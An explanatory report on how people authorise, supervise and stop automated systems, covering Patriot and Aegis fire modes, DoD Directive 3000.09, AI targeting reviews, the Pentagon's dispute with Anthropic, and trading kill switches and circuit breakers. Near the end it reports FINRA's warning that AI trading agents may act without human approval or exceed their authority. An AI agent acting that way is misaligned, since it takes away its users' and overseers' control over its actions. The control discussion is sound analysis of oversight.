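The commander therefore gives authorisation in advance, starting with the choice of mode. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software recommends a target and an operator must order the shot. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Aegis crews have a similar choice. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how crews enter "doctrine statements" into the ship's computer. These are rules for handling any radar track with a given speed, height, heading and identification. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at every track that fits the statement unless someone intervenes.

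The same rules set the area and the class of target. A captain who wants to allow automatic fire only at enemy missiles has to define them by what the system's sensors measure, such as a minimum speed, a maximum altitude and a range of headings. The system can also fire on a friendly aircraft within those limits.

The rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may shoot, set a further limit. Under "weapons free", air defenders may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. An Aegis crew can override automatic fire by breaking off one engagement, or withdraw the authority for it by changing the mode. They can also turn a key that prevents the weapons from firing. If the captain dies, command passes to the next senior officer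 aboard, but the captain's settings remain in force until somebody changes them.

Requiring a person to approve each shot does not remove the risk of error. In July 1988 the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes authorised the missiles that destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards the ship.

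### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March, and both men aboard died. The Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired at the aircraft.

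The rules of engagement allowed the crew to shoot down an anti-radiation missile in self-defence without asking their headquarters, and the board found that they had followed those rules. It attributed much of the fault to earlier decisions. The software's criteria for recognising such a missile covered many types found around the world, though Iraq's known weapons justified a much narrower definition. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace than they should have had. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

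On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, found that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's book, commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". She had not ordered anyone to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched at once. The crew had taken the launchers off standby without realising that this also gave the system permission to shoot.

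In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each real target. If the software had misread only one flight in 10,000, it would still have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine missiles. The board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which relied on crews trusting the software, and recommended giving operators more control.

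### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense sets out its general rules for such weapons in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive replaced a 2012 version and was the first major update since then, according to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). It is internal policy that binds the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

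The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is also operator-supervised if its design lets an operator end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a given model. A ship that fires at anything matching a doctrine statement is therefore autonomous, even if an officer is watching.

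The central clause requires designers of both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate". Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who says the phrase requires broader human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use the weapon, rather than manual control. A commander could meet this requirement by studying the area and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

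This makes the clause flexible enough to cover both a rifle sight and a missile shield, but also a weak limit, because an outsider reviewing a bad shot could not tell from the wording whether the commander had used enough judgement. The clause governs the design of weapons, while a separate one requires the people who authorise, direct or operate them to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Most of the definite limits come from the rules of engagement and the settings entered for a particular mission.

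### Senior review and its exemptions

The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them for operational use. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second. All three must agree each time, so each review is a multi-person authorisation with *k* = *n* = 3.

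At the first stage, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and minimises the consequences of failure. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. At the second stage, they want evidence from tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to deceive the weapon. Developers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and there must be a system for monitoring the weapon. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later change substantially, the review starts again.

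The three officials approve a type of weapon, and field commanders decide when to use it. The public knows little about how the review has worked. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review under the 2012 version of the directive. When asked in 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) were more favourable. They thought the new flowchart and working group had turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, though the new version added no major limits.

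Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships; supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships; and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. For bases and crewed vehicles and ships, the exemption applies only to intercepting attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx qualify for this exemption in their usual roles.

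Exempt defensive weapons may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so a gun that selected individual soldiers would still need review. But the Pentagon's definition of materiel is broad enough to include crewed aircraft. If a battery made the same mistake about a Tornado today, the aircraft would be a permitted type of target.

There are good reasons for the exemption. A defensive system protects a known place, and an enemy who keeps away from that place is in no danger. Exempt weapons must also meet the same standards of design, testing and training as others, and officials should document why each weapon qualifies. But the exemption removes the highest level of review in the situations where a supervisor has the least time to correct an error.

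The directive doesn't cover autonomous systems that aren't weapons, and it excludes mines and all cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add such systems to the directive.

### Ending an engagement

The Department of Defense requires testing to provide enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This is an automatic stop at limits people set in advance, and it works only if the weapon detects that it has reached them. A weapon that mistakes a Tornado jet for a missile will not stop, because its measurements still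 fall within the limits.

The directive separately requires every weapon's controls to include clear procedures for trained operators to switch its functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI also call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But only an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, allow a person to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive permits other autonomous weapons if they pass the senior review, and one operating beyond radio contact might not receive a stop order.

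The directive explicitly allows some risk of error. Under its definition of "failure", minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. It does not mean reducing the risk as far as possible, which would require the weapon never to fire.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, which otherwise requires three officials to agree. Basumallik and colleagues describe how Congress has responded with reporting requirements. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration in unclassified form. Earlier acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and annual reports until the end of 2029 on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous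 weapons. None of these provisions gives the committees a veto.

Monitoring after deployment looks weaker in practice than on paper. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials responsible for ten of more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects in use. Four said their requirements did not align with the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey doesn't show that anyone broke the directive.

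### The memorandum of 5 June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, requires the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update must ensure that the AI systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

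The 90 days ended on 3 September. Later that month, the Washington Post reported that the new directive was still not public, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*. No revised text appears to have been released by early December. The Pentagon may have signed one without releasing it, in which case it had to brief the defence committees. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public one, and nobody outside the government can tell whether anything has changed.

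The memorandum does show the direction the President wanted. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and calls for systems that are "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. It never uses the phrase "human judgment". It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which excludes machines. But a commander who switches on a fully automatic weapon is also part of that chain, so the chain can be respected without a person approving each target. Under a closing clause, the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

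NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the military's targeting doctrine that went further. The Pentagon approved it that April without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. It also states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That reply describes current practice, so it does not contradict what the doctrine anticipates for the future.

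Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 2027. The planners' memo states that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent writes that a new command needs authority from Congress, but according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the President can create one under existing law and notify Congress afterwards. The plans published so far cover organisation and buying equipment, and do not change who may authorise a weapon to fire.

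International law is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Unnamed sources told the Post that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from a draft United Nations text in September 2026. According to Segye Ilbo, these included requirements that AI weapons operate predictably and reliably and that a person review AI-selected targets before an attack. The text would not have been binding, but it could have become the basis of a treaty.

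### Can a machine start a war?

A defensive battery that fires on a foreign aircraft by mistake could start a conflict that neither Congress nor the President chose. American lawyers have long accepted that the President may repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress to declare war, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in the *Prize Cases* of 1863. Military commanders also have standing authority to defend their units against a hostile act or a clear sign of hostile intent. If an incoming missile is real, these powers provide a firm legal basis for authorising in advance the decision to shoot it down.

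A state that responds to an imaginary attack has no sudden attack to repel. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2019), Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray considered, mainly under international law, how states might use machine learning to decide on the use of force. One likely mistake is for a state to believe in good faith, but wrongly, that it is under attack. International lawyers call this "putative" self-defence, which Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini discuss in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026). Whether such a mistake can excuse the use of force is disputed.

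The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is the main American statute on the subject. It requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending armed forces into hostilities, and to report within 48 hours if he sends them without a declaration of war. He must then end their involvement within 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal requires it, unless Congress approves. The President cannot consult Congress before a response that takes seconds, but he can still meet the reporting and withdrawal requirements because they take effect after the shooting.

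However, they apply only if the armed forces have entered "hostilities", which the resolution does not define. During the 2011 bombing of Libya, which included drone strikes, the Obama administration argued that the 60-day limit did not apply, partly because American troops faced little risk and the fighting was unlikely to escalate. By that reasoning, an exchange of fire between uncrewed systems might never trigger the limit. Critics replied that the resolution does not make American casualties a condition.

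The most workable answer is to judge the commander's earlier decisions about where to place the battery and which mode to use, along with what she knew about the risk of false alarms. This approach is easiest to defend when the battery intercepts an attack close to whatever is being attacked. Automatic retaliation against the launch site would be much harder to justify, because it would use force in another country based on a sensor reading. Directive 3000.09 reflects a similar distinction, since its exemption for local defence covers interception but not a counterstrike. The three Pentagon officials who conduct senior review could approve a counterstrike weapon as equipment, but they cannot grant the power to start hostilities, which belongs to Congress. No court has ruled on the question, and courts have usually avoided deciding war powers cases.

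### When software proposes the targets

Much military AI supports decisions rather than firing weapons. This software sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and a person accepts or rejects them. Amoroso and colleagues argue that this arrangement can leave people formally in charge but with little real authority. They distinguish time pressure caused by the threat itself, as after a missile warning, from time pressure caused by superiors who expect people to keep pace with the software. In the first case, checking the software's output may use up the time the software was supposed to save.

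Reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on unnamed sources, described several programs that generated lists of targets for Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. One source said that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Reviewers felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. A program called Lavender marked people as suspected militants. Another source described spending about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The reports put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent.

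If that account is accurate, the check was almost useless against the errors that mattered, because a man whom the program had wrongly marked would pass it. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice violated the duty to take precautions in attack, but their conclusion depends on the reporting being right. The Israeli military has disputed it and says that its systems are tools for analysts who examine each target themselves.

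The psychological part of the argument has broader support. Researchers have found automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, in aviation and other work under time pressure. Amoroso and colleagues add that the recommendation is on the screen, while the reasons against it take effort to find. Officers also have a career incentive to accept the recommendation, because an officer who overrides the software and is wrong will probably take the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software.

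American forces face similar volumes. According to Segye Ilbo, the Post reported that they used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One person checking them all would have had less than a minute and a half for each. The military presumably used many reviewers, and the total alone isn't enough to tell how carefully they worked.

Directive 3000.09 does little to prevent hasty approval of targets suggested by software. Software that only produces a list of targets may not count as a weapon system. If it is part of one, the Department of Defense classifies the weapon as semi-autonomous as long as operators keep control over the decision to select targets, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. The system could stay in that category even if an operator approved every suggestion, spending 20 seconds on each. The directive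 still requires that systems be designed for appropriate human judgement, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of targets per reviewer.

Amoroso and colleagues propose better interfaces, clearly assigned responsibility and training against automation bias, preferably required by a treaty. Training alone would do little for officers who still have to meet a quota. Limiting how many targets each reviewer may approve per hour would address the cause more directly, but the military would lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

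### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disagreed over who may limit the military's use of those models. They had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans, while Hegseth said the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

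Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. According to an analysis published by Fudan University, a federal court issued an injunction against the designation. Such an injunction does not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms.

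The Pentagon argues that limits on military force should come from the law and from officials who answer to voters. Wei and Shu (2026) develop a version of this argument in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They warn that a supplier can shape military decisions without any command authority, by refusing certain uses, changing the model in an update or withdrawing the service. They recommend making models replaceable and keeping the rules, records and final approval in software that the state owns. Their proposal is untested and promotes their own design, but it would make a supplier's refusal less serious.

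The first argument for the company's position is that the existing limits are weak. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons after review, one official can waive that review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. A contractual ban would still apply after a rewrite, for as long as the contract lasted. The developer may also know more than the buyer about where its model fails. That knowledge better supports a limit based on the model's unreliability, which tests can confirm or refute, than one based on the company's view of which military operations are right.

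The June memorandum adopts the Pentagon's position as government policy. The White House directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on. Companies may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

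These rules protect troops from a supplier that switches off their software during an operation. They also prevent a developer from shutting down a model in military use after discovering a dangerous fault. The developer could warn the government, but it would have to rely on officials to withdraw the model or approve a repair.

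## Automated trading: kill switches and trading halts

Securities regulators have long assumed that human judgement alone cannot stop a runaway market in time. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. Trading programs are now so fast that a firm can ruin itself before its staff know what is wrong. Brokers, exchanges and regulators therefore each control a different means of stopping trades.

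### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed Knight's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a program for small investors' orders. In late July, Knight's technicians installed code for it on SMARS, the router that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them for execution. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody did.

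The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Seven servers handled orders with that setting correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

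Knight's system sent the first warnings at about 8:01 a.m., when SMARS processed some orders for trading before the market opened. By 9:30 it had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which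 activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of shares. It lost more than $460 million.

**$460 million ÷ 45 min ≈ $10.2 million per minute**

If the loss had grown at a constant rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. The actual loss did not grow evenly, because it depended on the prices at which Knight could later sell the shares. Knight was still at risk after the router stopped, because it still held the positions.

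Knight had set a $2 million limit for the 33 Account but had not connected the limit to the router. The unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million per second over 45 minutes. At that rate, an automatic stop at the limit would have taken effect in less than a second. A supervisor could not have acted that fast but could have disconnected the router within a few minutes. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They looked for the cause first, although they could have stopped the router without finding it.

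### The broker's checks

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which it published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade under the broker's identity. Their systems must block orders that have an erroneous price or size, appear to duplicate earlier orders, or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. Only authorised people may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately.

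The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A customer's program may choose what to buy, but the customer generally cannot loosen the limits on it. The SEC allows a narrow exception. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a customer only if that customer is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. A broker may also use another company's software if it properly investigates the software and keeps exclusive control over it.

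In practice, some brokers have given up control of their financial thresholds. *Market Access Rule*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that let a trading venue set these thresholds unilaterally. FINRA also expects firms to make sure that temporarily changed limits return to their original values. Otherwise, if someone raises a limit for one busy morning and forgets to lower it, authority meant to be temporary becomes permanent.

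The rule requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and the chief executive to certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 stating only that the firm had "processes" for compliance. The SEC called this an unintentional drafting error but still found a violation. More seriously, Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, and agreed to hire an independent consultant.

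### The European kill function

In the European Union, Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm that uses trading algorithms to have an emergency stop that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue to which it is connected. A firm asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) whether it needed a single button for all its systems. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA replied by describing the required result, that the firm can cancel any or all outstanding orders at once.

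The regulation's chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems* also requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This lets it stop one faulty program without cancelling everyone else's orders. Knight's staff lacked that kind of information when they looked at the 33 Account.

The regulation also requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. This requirement deals with an absent operator more directly than most rules in this field, but the firm still has to decide whose order prevails if two people disagree.

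The kill function in Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders, but almost all the damage at Knight came from orders that had already become trades. Cancelling the waiting orders would have achieved little if SMARS had immediately sent more. To address this problem, other parts of the regulation require a firm to limit how many times a strategy can repeat automatically. Once the strategy reaches that limit, the system must shut off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm that gives clients direct access to a market must also be able to block or cancel their orders automatically. The United Kingdom kept these requirements after leaving the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority publishes them in its own version of the chapter, last updated in October 2025.

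### What the exchange can stop

If a firm's own controls fail, the trading venue can intervene. Under a companion EU regulation, 2017/584, a venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or its regulator suspends the member. The venue sees the orders on its own market but not the firm's reasons for them or its positions elsewhere, so it may hesitate to cut off a firm that might simply be trading heavily.

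Price bands and market-wide halts work without anyone having to identify the faulty firm. In the United States, the "limit up–limit down" system prevents trades outside a moving band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large stocks, the band is 5 per cent either way for most of the day, so if the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the market for a stock is stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

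The market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US-listed shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading until the next day. Exchanges propose these thresholds and the SEC approves them. The SEC can also suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, but only if the President confirms that he does not disapprove.

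### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

The price bands were a response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, reported on the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., when prices had already been falling that day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500.

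The company had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. The company had taken more than five hours to sell that many in an earlier sale, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to each other. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

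The high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their holdings by only about 200. Trading volume was high, but standing orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and then began to recover.

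Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* how the pause worked. Many investors leave orders to sell automatically if the price drops to a chosen level, and one such sale can set off the next. Stop Logic is designed to pause trading before such a cascade moves the price beyond a set range. For the E-mini, that range was six index points, or about 0.6 per cent at that day's low. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place.

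The five-second pause gave most people no time to think, but it allowed trading programs to adjust and new buy orders to collect. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries who normally buy and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far fewer than the fund was selling, so other buyers had to absorb the rest. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, even as prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on stopping the original seller. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one crash is not enough to tell how prices would have moved without it.

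Automatic stops had a different effect in the stock market. As prices fell, many firms' systems paused trading so that staff could check their data and risks. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed many of the buyers while investors were still sending sell orders. The only bids left for some of those orders were placeholder quotes, which market makers had posted far from the real price to satisfy a duty to quote, and shares sold for a penny. Unlike a pause by an exchange, which stops buyers and sellers together, a firm's own pause leaves everyone else trading with one fewer participant.

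The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger that day because the index never reached the threshold, which was higher then than it is now. In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute halt across all American exchanges for any covered stock that moved 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. Price bands, which replaced that rule from 2013, prevent trades at extreme prices, whereas the halt took effect only after such a trade had occurred.

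### Reopening and cancelled trades

An exchange usually restarts a halted market with an auction. It collects orders without executing them, finds the price at which the most shares can be traded, and executes those trades all at that price. Continuous trading then resumes. The Chicago exchange ended its five-second pause with the same kind of auction it uses at the start of each day. American stocks also reopen by auction after a pause, and the exchange can extend the pause if the auction price would fall outside set limits.

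After a market-wide halt, the exchange lets everyone trade again once the set time has passed and the auction produces an acceptable price. Nobody has to certify that the cause of the halt is gone. When a single firm's program is stopped, its fault may still be there, so the EU requires a person to turn a repeating strategy back on.

Exchanges can also cancel completed trades under rules for "clearly erroneous" executions. After the market closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel all trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60 per cent or more away from the stock's 2:40 price, more than 20,000 trades in total. If a stock was trading at $40 at 2:40, a sale at $16 was cancelled, but someone who sold at $17 lost more than half the stock's value and had no remedy.

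Choosing the threshold afterwards also gave traders a reason to withdraw during the crash, when the market most needed buyers. Firms told the investigators that they had worried about cancellations. If a trader bought a falling share and resold it, the exchange might cancel only the purchase, leaving him owing shares he didn't have. Exchanges have since adopted fixed numerical thresholds, and trades inside the price bands now generally stand.

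Cancellation helped Knight little because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, those whose prices had moved at least 30 per cent from the opening. The other trades stood because Knight's counterparties had relied on them. A broad right to cancel would have shifted part of Knight's loss to them and given brokers less reason to test their systems.

### Do halts make panics worse?

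One of critics' two main arguments against trading halts is that a halt spreads trouble to other markets. In 2010 only the New York Stock Exchange used "liquidity replenishment points", which slowed trading in a stock after a sharp move. Regulators suspected that these had made the flash crash worse by sending orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. This is a reason to coordinate halts across exchanges, as American rules now do, but a weak objection to halting trading everywhere at once.

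Trading halts can cause problems even when they are coordinated. On 24 August 2015, the American price bands caused almost 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. When some of a fund's shares were not trading, traders could not easily value the fund, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Exchanges later changed how they reopen halted stocks.

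The second argument is that halts may create a "magnet effect". As a price nears the threshold, traders may rush to sell before the halt stops them, which pushes the price to the threshold sooner. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest losses. That comparison is weak evidence by itself because the countries differed in many other ways.

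Studies of daily price limits have produced mixed results. A 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange by David Cho and colleagues found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, with only weak evidence of the same at the lower one. By contrast, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018), which covered all ordinary domestic shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011, found that trading tended to calm down as a price approached its limit, more so for falls than for rises. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015), which covered the same period, also found that prices were more likely to continue in the same direction the next day than to reverse. The limits may therefore have calmed trading while delaying some of the fall.

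China's experience with a market-wide halt was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when its main index moved 5 per cent and ended trading for the day at 7 per cent. The index fell through both thresholds on the first day. Three days later it did so again within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the system that night. Once trading resumed after the pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day, so they had good reason to sell quickly. Prices might have fallen sharply without the rule, but the speed of the fall after the pause fits the magnet effect.

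More recent American evidence is also divided. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model in which volatility rises steeply near the threshold and makes a halt more likely, and found support for this pattern in market data. The American circuit breaker triggered four times in March 2020, each time at the 7 per cent level and never twice on the same day. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but its members were judging their own system and had only four halts to study.

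Even if a magnet effect leads some traders to rush towards the threshold, the halt can still give buyers time to arrive. Regulators can reduce the rush by leaving a wide gap between thresholds. Under the American rules, the gap between the first and second halts is six percentage points, compared with two under the Chinese rules.

### Trading agents built on AI models

These rules mostly do not depend on how a trading program works. The EU defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. An agent built on a language model would meet that definition if it did this. In the United States, its orders would have to pass the same broker checks as any other order.

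In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that their chains of reasoning may be hard to audit. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop and how to restrict what agents can do. The report created no new legal duties.

Checks on orders suit such agents fairly well, because a broker can block an oversized order without understanding why the agent sent it. They work less well if an agent spreads its trading over several brokers, since each broker sees only its own share and applies its own limit. They also cannot stop many separate agents from reacting to the same news in the same way if every order is within its limit. In that case, price bands and market-wide halts would have to stop them.

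## Aircraft collision warnings and driver override in automated cars

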